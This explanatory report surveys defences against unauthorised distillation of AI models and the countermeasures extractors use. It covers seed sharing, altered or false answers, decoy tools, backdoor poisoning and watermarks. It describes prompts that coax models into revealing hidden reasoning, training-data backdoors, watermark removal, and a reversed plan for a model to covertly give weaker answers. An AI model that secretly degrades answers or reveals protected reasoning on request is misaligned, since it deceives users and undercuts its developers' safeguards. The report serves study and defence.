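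An older paraphrasing program failed to repair the answers, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded when prompted to delete irrelevant remarks and write in a plain tone. After the repair, answers in the longer styles were especially good training material because they contained more detail. Since the repairing model is free to download and about the same size as the teacher, this defence should stop only extractors who don't look at their data or can't afford to clean it.

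The defence also depends heavily on the detector. Ngo and Chattopadhyay mixed altered and ordinary answers in the training data and found that the students did clearly worse only when at least 75% were altered. At 50% or less, the students did about as well as with ordinary answers, so the defence would have almost no effect on an extractor whose accounts escape detection half the time.

The researchers left the effect on wrongly flagged customers to future work. Such a customer might ask for help with an invoice and get an answer that discusses music theory first. The answer could also be wrong. In one example with a stronger setting, the model rounded 50 minutes to 0.83 of an hour and calculated a babysitter's pay as $9.96 instead of $10.

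### Lossless sampling

Diao and colleagues change only the random numbers the teacher uses to pick tokens, leaving its probabilities as they were. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Providers normally use a new seed for each request.

Under lossless anti-distillation sampling, the provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions from each group an account has asked. The group and the count together determine the random seed used to generate the answer. If fifty accounts each ask their first question from the same group, all fifty answers use the same random numbers.

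The teacher in the earlier example names Canberra as Australia's capital with a probability of 0.7, Sydney with 0.2 and Melbourne with 0.1. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "Canberra" below 0.7, "Sydney" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "Melbourne" above that. Suppose an extractor asks the question twice from each of fifty accounts. Normally, this gives 100 independent answers, from which the extractor can estimate all three probabilities. With shared seeds, the teacher draws the same two numbers for every account, for example 0.31 and then 0.83. All fifty accounts then get "Canberra" followed by "Sydney", so the extractor pays for 100 answers but learns only as much as it would from two.

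"Lossless" here means that each answer an account receives has exactly the same probabilities as it would without the defence, and that the account's answers are independent of one another. The defence links only answers given to different accounts, so a customer with one account could compare any number of answers and find no trace of it.

Standard machine learning theory explains why this hurts an extractor. The gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent examples. With K accounts making T queries each, n is normally K × T. If every account makes the same request, the defence reduces n to T, which makes the gap √K times as large, or about seven times for fifty accounts. If the questions vary, n becomes N × T, where N is the number of groups they fall into. The guarantee therefore matters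 only when N is much smaller than K, as when many accounts concentrate on a narrow task.

Diao's team tested language models with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. They had the teacher reword each training question nine times and answered all ten versions. To imitate imperfect grouping, questions in the same group shared a seed only 70% of the time. The students' accuracies, in per cent, were:

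| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | Lossless sampling | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 26% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 44% |

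The defence removed between a fifth and just under half of what the students would have gained. (The paper's text gives larger reductions for GSM8K than its table does.) These results don't follow from the guarantee, because the tests used at least 7,500 groups and only ten versions of each question. They also depend on the extractor asking for the same thing many times. If it asked 100,000 quite different questions once each, shared random numbers would probably make little difference, since the answers would differ anyway.

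Accurate grouping mattered more in a test with image generators. Diao and colleagues measured the quality of the student's pictures with FID, a score that is lower for better pictures. The score rose from 8.5 to 29.8 when all the randomness was shared and the grouping was perfect, but only to 9.2 when 70% of the randomness was shared and 30% of requests went to a random group.

An extractor could also send all its similar questions through one account, whose answers are independent by design. This would make the account busier, more specialised and therefore easier to detect, so the defence works best alongside limits on individual accounts. The extractor could instead reword questions so that they land in different groups, though the provider keeps the grouping secret. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy is not a formal guarantee.

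The defence also affects honest users, but only when they compare answers. If 300 students each asked the model the same question for the first time, they would all receive the same answer. In the example above, an unlucky draw would mean the whole class read that the capital is Sydney, whereas normally about 210 of them would read "Canberra". Diao and colleagues mention researchers who test a model through many accounts and recommend that providers offer them separate access.

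### Nine simple defences compared

Research on elaborate defences does not show how well simpler ones would work. Jiang tested three simple ways of altering finished answers, each at three settings. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 answers from the teacher, Qwen3-14B, about mathematics, programming and general requests. The benchmarks were MATH-500 for competition mathematics, HumanEval+ for programming and MT-Bench for conversation, where another model marks the answers from 1 to 10. The last column gives the harm to honest users, averaged over the benchmarks.

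| Defence | Student's mathematics (%) | Student's programming (%) | Student's conversation | Loss in the teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
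| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Of the 27 student scores under a defence, 26 are within 7% of the score without one. Many of these differences are probably noise. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the student's apparent improvement from 91.5% to 93.9% means four more correct programs. On 500 mathematics problems, chance can easily move a score by two points.

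Deliberately wrong answers harmed customers more than student models. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by 23.5%, but the student's was almost unchanged. The student's conversation got slightly worse with each increase in wrong answers. Jiang suggests that the wrong answers damaged the student's general way of responding more than its ability to solve structured problems. A real extractor could also check the mathematical answers and discard the wrong ones.

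Removing the reasoning was the only defence with a large effect, and only in mathematics. A student trained on bare answers misses the steps and also learns to answer at once. Jiang reports that the student ended up substantially worse at mathematics than before distillation. Programming was unaffected, probably because a program sets out its own solution step by step. If the teacher returns a function that sorts a list, the student can learn the method from the code without any explanation. Most MT-Bench questions concern subjects such as writing and role play, which depend less on long chains of reasoning.

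This gives providers a reason to hide reasoning traces rather than paraphrase answers, though it also suggests that hiding them does little to stop a student model learning to code. But Jiang's programming problems were short, and hiding the reasoning could matter more for repairs to large programs, where the final code leaves out the failed attempts.

Jiang acknowledges other limits to the experiment. The teacher and student belong to the same model family, which may make distillation easier, and the model that marked the conversations was the student's starting version. The extractor also trained on every answer as received, so a more sophisticated one should do at least as well.

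Nearly all of these experiments use small open models in place of frontier models. The teacher in Savani's tests has 7 billion parameters and was itself distilled from a larger DeepSeek model. Diao's teacher is much larger, but its students had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and worked on short problems. A student further behind its teacher may depend more on seeing each step, which would make these defences more effective against someone copying a frontier model. But a company that trains frontier models can repair damaged answers with far better tools than the 14-billion-parameter model that undid the stylistic defence.

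## Decoys and false answers for suspected extractors

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence changes the style of answers to flagged users but tries to keep the content correct. A provider could go further and give suspected extractors false material, which is defensive data poisoning in the strict sense. It can use decoys, false material that honest users should never notice, such as an invented entry in a list of tools. It can secretly give flagged accounts worse answers. Or it can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the student model behave normally until it meets a trigger, which is a certain word or situation.

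American security agencies now recommend some of these measures in a September advisory, summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). When providers suspect extraction, they can limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style, present correct information through different reasoning paths, or switch to a less capable model without notice. Once they confirm it, they can alter responses without notice. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* describes the advice as "deceptive responses", although most of the measures for suspected extractors leave the information correct.

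It is hard to tell how much of this providers already do. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentioned real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance" but did not explain them. These defences might include false answers, or only shorter reasoning.

### Fake tools in Claude Code

The most specific evidence of a decoy comes from an accidental leak at the end of March 2026, when Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, this exposed more than 512,000 lines, and Anthropic confirmed the leak and attributed it to human error. The leak exposed the software around the Claude model, which tells it how to use tools (Fortune, 2026), but not the model's weights.

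Developers who read Claude Code's source code found an anti-distillation option. When it is on, Claude Code uses an extra field in its requests to ask Anthropic's server for "fake_tools". Many readers took this to mean that the server would add invented tools to the instructions Claude receives.

A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. For a coding agent that can read files and run tests, the server could add a definition for a fake tool called "trace_imports". If someone records sessions in which Claude calls this tool and trains a student model on them, the student may learn to call it too, and those calls will fail because the tool doesn't exist.

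It is difficult to get a decoy tool into an extractor's recording. Someone who records traffic on the customer's side captures the request before the server adds the decoy, so the recorded list contains only real tools. The decoy appears only if Claude mentions or calls it in a reply. But a call would also disrupt an honest customer's work, since Claude Code would respond that no such tool is available. If Claude never uses the decoy, honest customers notice nothing, but the recording contains almost no trace of it. The decoy would work better against an extractor who asks Claude to list its tools and copies the list.

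For this reason, one analysis of the code suggested that "fake_tools" might be the name of an experiment that works in some other way. The leak can't confirm or rule this out because it contained the program that customers run, not the server's code. It also doesn't show whether the option was in use, which depended on several conditions, including a switch that Anthropic controls remotely. Anthropic confirmed the leak, but it is not known to have publicly confirmed serving fake tools to anyone. A second anti-distillation option in the same code worked only for Anthropic's own staff, which suggests that the company was still experimenting.

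Even an active decoy of this kind would be easy to avoid. An extractor who writes its own program never sends the field, and a proxy can delete it from Claude Code's requests. The option could therefore mainly affect people who collect ordinary users' Claude Code sessions without modifying them. Since the leak, these people also know to look for tools that don't belong to Claude Code.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

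Anthropic documented silent degradation much more clearly, although it was not aimed at distillation. The system card published with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, described limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which said that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The same passage said that the safeguards against distillation would be visible.

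The card listed three ways to make Fable less effective. Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors to shift the model's internal activations, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay did, or train the model slightly further in a way that changes few parameters. In each case, the user would still get an answer from Fable, but a weaker one.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could be severe. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, they would account for at most 0.1% of traffic, and at least 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users.

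Researchers objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted Anthropic's right to use filters that notify the user, but he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

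Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports the company's explanation. A visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. It concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff".

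The 11 June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the replacement. In Claude's apps, these requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, as suspected distillation attempts already did. On the API, they fail with a stated reason unless the developer has chosen automatic fallback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The change does help those users, because they can recognise and report a mistake. The *Understanding AI* article reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a visible downgrade from one of Fable's filters that week, but got a normal answer soon afterwards. A user who had received a slightly worse explanation without notice would probably have blamed the model or the question.

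The revised card also shows that hidden limits are difficult to build. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the underlying model and signs of apparent distress, which Anthropic investigated as a possible welfare concern. The released version did not increase these signs. Users would also probably soon notice a defence that makes a model fail repeatedly.

### How little poison might be enough

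Wrong answers appear to be an inefficient poison, since even making 30% of the answers wrong barely affected how well Jiang's student model did mathematics. A backdoor may need far fewer poisoned examples. In a 2025 study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training text were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish whenever they encountered a trigger phrase. The larger models needed roughly the same number as the smaller ones, even though they were trained on much more clean text.

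The two results are compatible. Jiang's wrong answers each taught something different, and correct answers to similar questions contradicted them. The 250 documents all taught the same rule, and the clean text didn't contradict it because the trigger didn't appear there.

In a set of 100,000 collected answers, 250 would be only 0.25%. But a provider has less control than the researchers, who wrote whole documents, including the trigger. In distillation, the extractor writes the questions and keeps its own copy of them, so the provider can't insert a trigger phrase into them. It has to use a trigger that already occurs in some questions, such as the name of a rare programming library, and alter only the answers to those questions.

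If one question in 1,000 mentions the library, an extractor has to ask 250,000 questions before the provider can supply 250 altered answers. If the extractor's filters remove nine altered answers out of ten, it has to ask 2.5 million for 250 to remain. A campaign as large as the ones Anthropic attributed to Alibaba could reach that number, but most smaller ones could not. A natural trigger also appears in some clean data, such as the extractor's own programming examples, and the student would learn the correct behaviour from those examples.

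The study also tested a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models trained from scratch. An extractor usually fine-tunes a trained model, and a provider would want a less obvious behaviour, such as writing code that fails under heavy use, so 250 examples may not be enough. Reinforcement learning might later remove the backdoor, but only if the training tasks include the trigger, because otherwise the student never shows the bad behaviour and there is nothing to correct.

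No provider is publicly known to have planted a harmful backdoor against distillation. The study makes the idea plausible but doesn't establish how well it would work.

### How extractors find false data

Jiang names consensus voting and answer verification as ways for an extractor to do better than by training on everything it receives. In consensus voting, the extractor asks a question several times and compares the answers. Suppose the provider independently falsifies each answer with a probability of 30%, and all other answers are correct. If the extractor asks each question three times and keeps only the questions on which at least two answers agree, it keeps about 78% of them. Nearly all the answers it keeps are correct, because two invented answers rarely match, but it pays for three times as many queries.

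If a provider gives the same false answer each time a question is asked, the extractor can't detect it by repeating the question and has to compare the answer with another model's. If the provider answers 70% of questions correctly and the second model is right on 80%, independently of where the provider lies, the two agree on the correct answer for 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of questions. The extractor also discards another 14%, where only the provider was correct. Those questions are the hardest for the second model, and their answers would probably have improved the student most, so poison can do harm even when a filter removes all of it.

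An extractor can avoid this loss in mathematics and programming by verifying answers, however difficult the problem. It can also check tool calls against the list of tools that exist. False answers are most likely to go undetected in subjects that are hard to check, but an honest customer who receives one by mistake in those subjects is just as unlikely to notice.

How easily an extractor can filter out a backdoor depends on what the backdoor does. Gibberish is easy to find, but a subtle security flaw in otherwise working code may pass every test the extractor runs. The extractor could compare the code with another model's or have a third model review it, but either check costs more and may still miss the flaw.

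An extractor can also test whether an account receives degraded answers by sending the same questions, with known solutions, through that account and one it believes the provider trusts. If the trusted account gets 90% right and the other 80%, 200 questions on each will usually reveal the difference. If the gap is only two percentage points, the extractor needs about 4,000 on each for the same confidence. Milder degradation is therefore harder to detect, but it also does less harm to the student model.

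Extractors apparently already do this kind of checking. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" among their methods. It also reports that their systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. The advisory's executive summary gives no figures on how often they succeed.

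### Whether providers should serve false answers

The best argument for serving false answers is that they make the extractor doubt everything it has collected. If 1% of 100,000 answers are false, the extractor has to check all 100,000 to find the 1,000 bad ones. At five cents per check, that costs $5,000, and it would cost the same if only ten answers were false. A provider might deter some extractors by claiming to serve false answers without actually doing so. But $5,000 is trivial for a large laboratory. The doubt is a bigger problem when checking an answer requires an expert's time or isn't possible.

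Secrecy also has a practical advantage over a ban, which alerts the operator at once. An operator who keeps receiving plausible but inferior answers gets no signal until they test for it, and meanwhile keeps spending money on poor training data. Supporters could add that someone who opened an account under a false identity to copy a product against its terms has a weak claim to accurate service.

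That argument applies to the extractor, but other people may read the answers, even when the provider is certain that an account takes part in extraction. Anthropic says that certain accounts relayed requests from Moonshot's customers. If it had sent false answers to those accounts, a customer who asked about the dose of a medicine could have received a wrong answer. A reseller's other customers, and companies whose API keys extractors have stolen, would face the same risk.

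If a detector flags an honest customer by mistake, a false answer can enter a contract or software before anyone notices, and the customer has no reason to appeal. Customers who are never flagged lose trust too, since they can't tell whether a poor answer is an ordinary error or a deliberate one. In February, Anthropic said it wanted to make outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Fable's hidden limits showed that customers may object to the possibility of secret degradation even if it almost never affects them.

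Switching suspected extractors to a weaker model is better than giving them false answers, because it lowers the quality of what they collect without deliberately telling anyone something false. If the provider also notifies the user, an honest customer can appeal or go elsewhere, although an extractor learns that it has been flagged. Switching models secretly also creates a billing problem. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models at its release, so a customer who paid the Fable price for an Opus answer would be overcharged unless the provider adjusted the bill.

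Backdoors raise the most serious objection because their effects continue after the extraction ends. A student model may end up in a hospital or bank whose staff have never heard of the extraction, and if its developer publishes the weights, the provider can't recall it. Someone else might also discover the trigger and use it. Anthropic objects to unauthorised distillation partly on the grounds that copied models are unlikely to retain safeguards and that open release multiplies the danger. A provider that makes this argument can hardly justify adding a hidden fault to the same models, unless the fault does no more than identify the copy.

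## Watermarks and fingerprints that pass into the copied model

A provider can use a watermark, a statistical pattern in its model's text, to identify a copied model without planting a harmful fault in the copy. Researchers often call a watermark used this way a fingerprint. Marking doesn't prevent copying, and Diao and colleagues describe its benefits as attribution and legal recourse. It may also deter extractors, but only those who expect a proven copy to have consequences for them, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer.

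### Counting favoured words

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, describe a widely used watermark that Kirchenbauer and co-authors introduced in 2023. It works like this for each token:

1. A program combines the last few tokens with a secret key to get a seed for a random choice.
2. The random choice puts a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, for instance a quarter, on a "green" list.
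3. The program adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, and the model then picks a token as usual.

The list changes with the preceding words, so "grey" may be green after "cold and" but not after "dark and". Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If G of the T tokens in a text are green, the test computes

z = (G − γT) / √( γ(1 − γ)T )

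The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of a random deviation. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a text of 10,000 tokens contains 2,700 green ones. Chance would give 2,500, with a typical deviation of 43, so z is about 4.6. About one in 500,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A text of 1,000 tokens with the same 27% share would have a z of 1.5, which unmarked text reaches about 7% of the time.

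In SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, the model draws several candidate tokens from its normal probabilities. A secret rule, set by a key, then picks one through a knockout tournament, without adding a bonus to any token's score. Averaged over possible keys, each token keeps its original probability.

New Claude models use a version of this method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company adopted it to comply with the EU's AI Act and doesn't present it as a defence against distillation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that it applies worldwide. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the same EU code on marking, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?*

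A watermark needs places where several words would do equally well. Anthropic acknowledges that code, which often has to be exact, generally carries less of the watermark. This makes watermarking less useful against distillation, since coding was a main target of several reported campaigns.

### How a student inherits the pattern

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student trained on watermarked text carries a weak version of the pattern. The paper calls such text radioactive. Training makes the text's tokens more probable, and an unusually large share of them are green. The student doesn't learn the secret rule, so it prefers green tokens only after word sequences like those in its training data.

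The team had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in all. They then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. How little marked data they could detect depended on their access to the student and their knowledge of its training data:

| Access to the student | Provider has the marked text the student trained on | Provider has only similar marked text |
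|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1% marked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text answers only | 1% marked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

Here p is the probability that a model with no exposure to the watermark would score at least as high. If the student's weights are public, the provider can feed marked text through the student and check whether each token it predicts is green. Otherwise, the provider has to ask the student questions and count green tokens in the answers, looking only at word sequences common in the teacher's marked text. This took about 10,000 queries. The middle column assumes the provider kept the exchanges and knows which accounts collected them, so the last column is more realistic.

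A watermark is less likely to pass into a student model when its secret rule depends on more preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a rule based on one preceding token has 32,000 green lists, and a rule based on two has about a billion. A student trained on 14 million tokens sees most of those billion lists at most once. In a million tokens of a student's text, Pan's team found overwhelming evidence of the green-list mark when the rule used two preceding tokens, but none when it used three. With SynthID-Text, they found none even with two. However, *TextSeal* (2026), using a test that reads the student's probabilities, found that SynthID-Text passed reliably into a student trained on reasoning traces. Anthropic says only that its rule uses "a few words".

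A badly designed test can give a false positive. If the provider's questions contain marked text, the model may repeat phrases from them and so produce too many green tokens. In one such test, Sander's team got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on marked text. The false positives disappeared when the team counted each word sequence once and ignored any that had appeared in the question. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns of a different error, which arises when the watermark doesn't act on each token separately. A model that never trained on the teacher's output may then favour green tokens merely because it writes in a similar style.

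### Marks chosen for the student

An ordinary green-list watermark gives every green token the same bonus, however unsuitable the token is. Suppose the model has written "2 + 2 =" and gives "4" a probability of 0.999. If "4" isn't green and the green tokens share the remaining 0.001, a bonus of 6 multiplies their weight by about 400. The model then has a 29% chance of writing something wrong.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a proxy student to avoid this. The idea comes from antidistillation sampling, but the provider now wants to raise the proxy's preference for green tokens instead of its error. The bonus for a token x is

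λ · q(x) · ( g(x) − L )

where λ sets the strength, q(x) is the proxy's probability for the token, g(x) is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and L is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. If the proxy considers only four words possible after "The weather was cold and", the calculation could look like this:

| | grey | overcast | bleak | windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes | No | Yes | No |
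| Proxy's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bonus at λ = 1 | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

L is 0.6, so "grey" gets 0.5 × 0.4 and "overcast" gets 0.3 × −0.6. The method concentrates on high-probability words, which a student model is most likely to pick up. In the arithmetic example, the chance of a wrong answer stays close to 0.1% even at a strength of 140, provided the proxy also gives "4" a high probability. The proxy has to run once for every token.

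On school word problems, the teacher's accuracy was about 80% at a strength of 64, 60% at 172 and 40% at 384. When Xu's team matched the two methods for teacher accuracy, the new one gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09. They also measured false accusations in a demanding setting, where the student came from a different model family than the proxy and the tester saw only its text answers and didn't know its training data. With the threshold set so that none of 100 innocent students was flagged, the test detected 55% of the students trained on fingerprinted text, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. Zero errors in 100 trials could still mean a true error rate of up to about 3%, which is high for a public accusation. The teacher's accuracy in this test was 67%, so honest customers would get much less accurate answers, and the fingerprint would still miss almost half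 of the copies.

Xu and colleagues therefore expect providers to fingerprint only the answers to suspicious requests. A student would then train on a mixture of fingerprinted and ordinary answers, and the evidence weakened as the fingerprinted share fell. At small shares, both methods left little signal, even though this experiment used stronger marks that lowered the teacher's accuracy to about 50%.

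### Comparing the real key with decoys

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, proposes a test that doesn't count green tokens. The provider has the teacher answer a set of questions under the real key and again under 999 decoy keys it has never used for customers. For each key, it calculates how training on those answers would change the parameters of a small, unrelated model. It does the same with the suspect's answers, then removes the changes that ordinary models' answers also cause. If the suspect trained on the watermarked text, the remaining changes should resemble those for the real key more than those for the decoys. If it didn't, the real key would rank first in only one in 1,000 tests.

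Chang's team distilled 1,200 student models of 24 designs from one teacher's mathematical reasoning. At a false-accusation rate of one in 1,000, the new test caught 79% of the students when the watermark's rule used the shortest stretch of preceding text, while the older test caught 29%. With the longest stretch, the new test caught 45% and the older test caught 1.3%. Most of the students that the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

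These students had trained entirely on watermarked answers. With the longest stretch and a false accusation rate of 1 in 100, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the answers carried the mark. It caught over 90% of students once the share reached 75%. Sander's team had detected a 10% share from text answers alone, but it used a stronger kind of mark and much more training data.

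The provider also has to guess which subjects the extractor copied. In another experiment, the test caught 96% of student models with the shortest stretch when it used questions like those in their training data. It caught 3% with school word problems and none with programming questions. So failing to find the watermark in one subject is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the provider's outputs.

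### Marks in behaviour and grades

A provider can also mark a model's behaviour. *RedAct* (2026) tests small habits planted in records of an agent's work, such as an unnecessary check of the software environment. Student models repeated the clearest habits in 94% to 100% of runs, and the false-alarm rate was at most 1.9%. Habits tied to a particular tool or situation appeared in only 16% to 32%. Ma and colleagues planted a meaningless fact, "x137 = 666", in rewritten reasoning, and could usually identify a student model with as few as five questions. However, an extractor who notices the fact can delete it.

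*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can pass to a student model through grades alone. The student picks up a recognisable answer format and a preference for certain solution methods without seeing any text from the model that grades it. This could help against extractors who use a model only as a judge.

### How extractors can remove a mark

The simplest countermeasure is to have another model rewrite the answers before training. Pan's team did this with 200,000 questions and answers. For a green-list rule based on one preceding token, rewriting raised the p-value for 30,000 tokens of the student's text from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻⁷, which would still be convincing evidence of the watermark. The team then guessed the secret rule by comparing the student before and after training and treating words that had become more probable after a given token as probably green. When the rewriting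 model avoided those words, no evidence of the watermark remained.

Pan and colleagues also tried leaving the training data unchanged and lowering the scores of suspected green tokens whenever the finished student wrote text. This preserved the student's abilities and raised the p-value to about 0.01. Their figures suggest that a small part of the watermark survives, although they consider it thoroughly removed. The p-value fell from 0.10 at 10,000 tokens to 0.01 at 30,000, and if that trend continued it would be about 0.00002 at 100,000. A provider could easily collect that much text. Part of this research took place at Zhipu, which Anthropic later accused of extraction, but the team has published its code, so others can check the results.

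Combining several sources dilutes each provider's mark. If an extractor uses equal amounts of text from each of three teachers and from its own writers, each teacher's share is 25%, well below the 75% at which Chang's test becomes reliable. Pan and colleagues also found that watermarks from different teachers can interfere with one another.

Further training can weaken a watermark or hide it from some tests. When Sander's team further trained a marked student on human-written text, p rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which still made the watermark easy to detect. In Chang's experiments, with the false accusation rate set at one in 20, the new test still caught every student after reinforcement learning. But after further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning from other subjects, it caught only 3%, no better than chance. The older test caught 39% of those students, and a test with access to their weights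 and training data caught 92%. A developer who publishes the model's weights is therefore easier to catch than one who offers only an API. The extra fine-tuning also raised the students' mathematics scores by almost five points, so an extractor might do it anyway and hide the mark by accident.

### What a match would prove

Informal evidence of distillation is much weaker than a watermark test. A model may identify itself as Claude or ChatGPT because it was trained on an extractor's dataset, or because its training data included chat transcripts that people posted online. Shared phrases and similar mistakes are ambiguous for the same reason. Sander and colleagues note that developers can even train on another model's answers without knowing it, because workers they pay to write examples sometimes use ChatGPT.

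A watermark in general use doesn't fully solve this problem, because customers publish articles, emails and code comments written with Claude, which can all carry the same mark. Anthropic says the mark contains nothing that identifies a user or organisation. A match could therefore show that a model trained on Claude's text, but not that its developer collected the text through fraudulent accounts. Ordinary web pages would be a less likely explanation for a strong match on difficult mathematics. A provider could also use a separate key for accounts it suspects, so that a match would point to text from those accounts.

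Outsiders would also have to trust whoever runs the test. AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors, and most people still can't test for Claude's watermark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Anthropic has promised a detection service, but extractors could also use it to check whether their rewritten text still carries the mark. A provider could instead give the key to an independent auditor. The auditor would need to know how many tests the provider had already run, because testing 50 models that weren't distilled from the provider's model on five subjects each, at a 1% error rate, would produce two or three matches by chance.

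No provider is known to have published a test of this kind as evidence against a named model. Xu and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that companies lacked statistically sound methods to support claims of distillation, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's later accusations relied on evidence from accounts and traffic. Claude's watermark came too late for the May-to-July campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, because Anthropic began marking text with models launched in August.

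## Why the advantage shifts between defenders and extractors

Extractors study each new defence and change their methods, and providers then adjust their defences. Anthropic, OpenAI and American agencies described several rounds of this in 2026. How long either side stays ahead depends on how quickly it can adapt, what alternatives extractors have, and how much data they need.

### Moves and replies

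Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories reached it through proxy services. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the services replaced them. In February, Anthropic called these networks of accounts "hydra clusters". Even when Anthropic banned a whole pool of accounts at once, Alibaba had a second pool to move to.

An extractor whose account is banned keeps what it has learned. The same prompts and programs work from a new account, so the extractor can resume as soon as it opens or buys one.

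Hidden reasoning was a bigger obstacle because new accounts couldn't see it either, so extractors had to get the model to reveal it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Another laboratory told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek used replay, in which Claude writes out encrypted reasoning from an earlier conversation.

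Finding a working extraction technique takes experiments, like the 12,000 test requests that one laboratory sent. The extractor can then use it from every account until the provider blocks it. After that, rewording requests may get past a classifier, but it can't make replayed reasoning work again once the API ties reasoning to its original conversation.

Providers often respond more slowly than extractors because honest customers' software depends on the API. Anthropic applied its conversation check to new accounts months before applying it to older ones. Developers need advance notice of such changes, but extractors can also use it to learn which accounts and models will stay open longest.

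The latest results favour Anthropic. In October it reported a 10-to-100-fold fall in the reasoning that distillers obtained, though it admitted that it had not yet met a very sophisticated and persistent attempt at evasion. Its September report describes attackers who "continuously test our safeguards", and the company expects to keep changing those safeguards in response.

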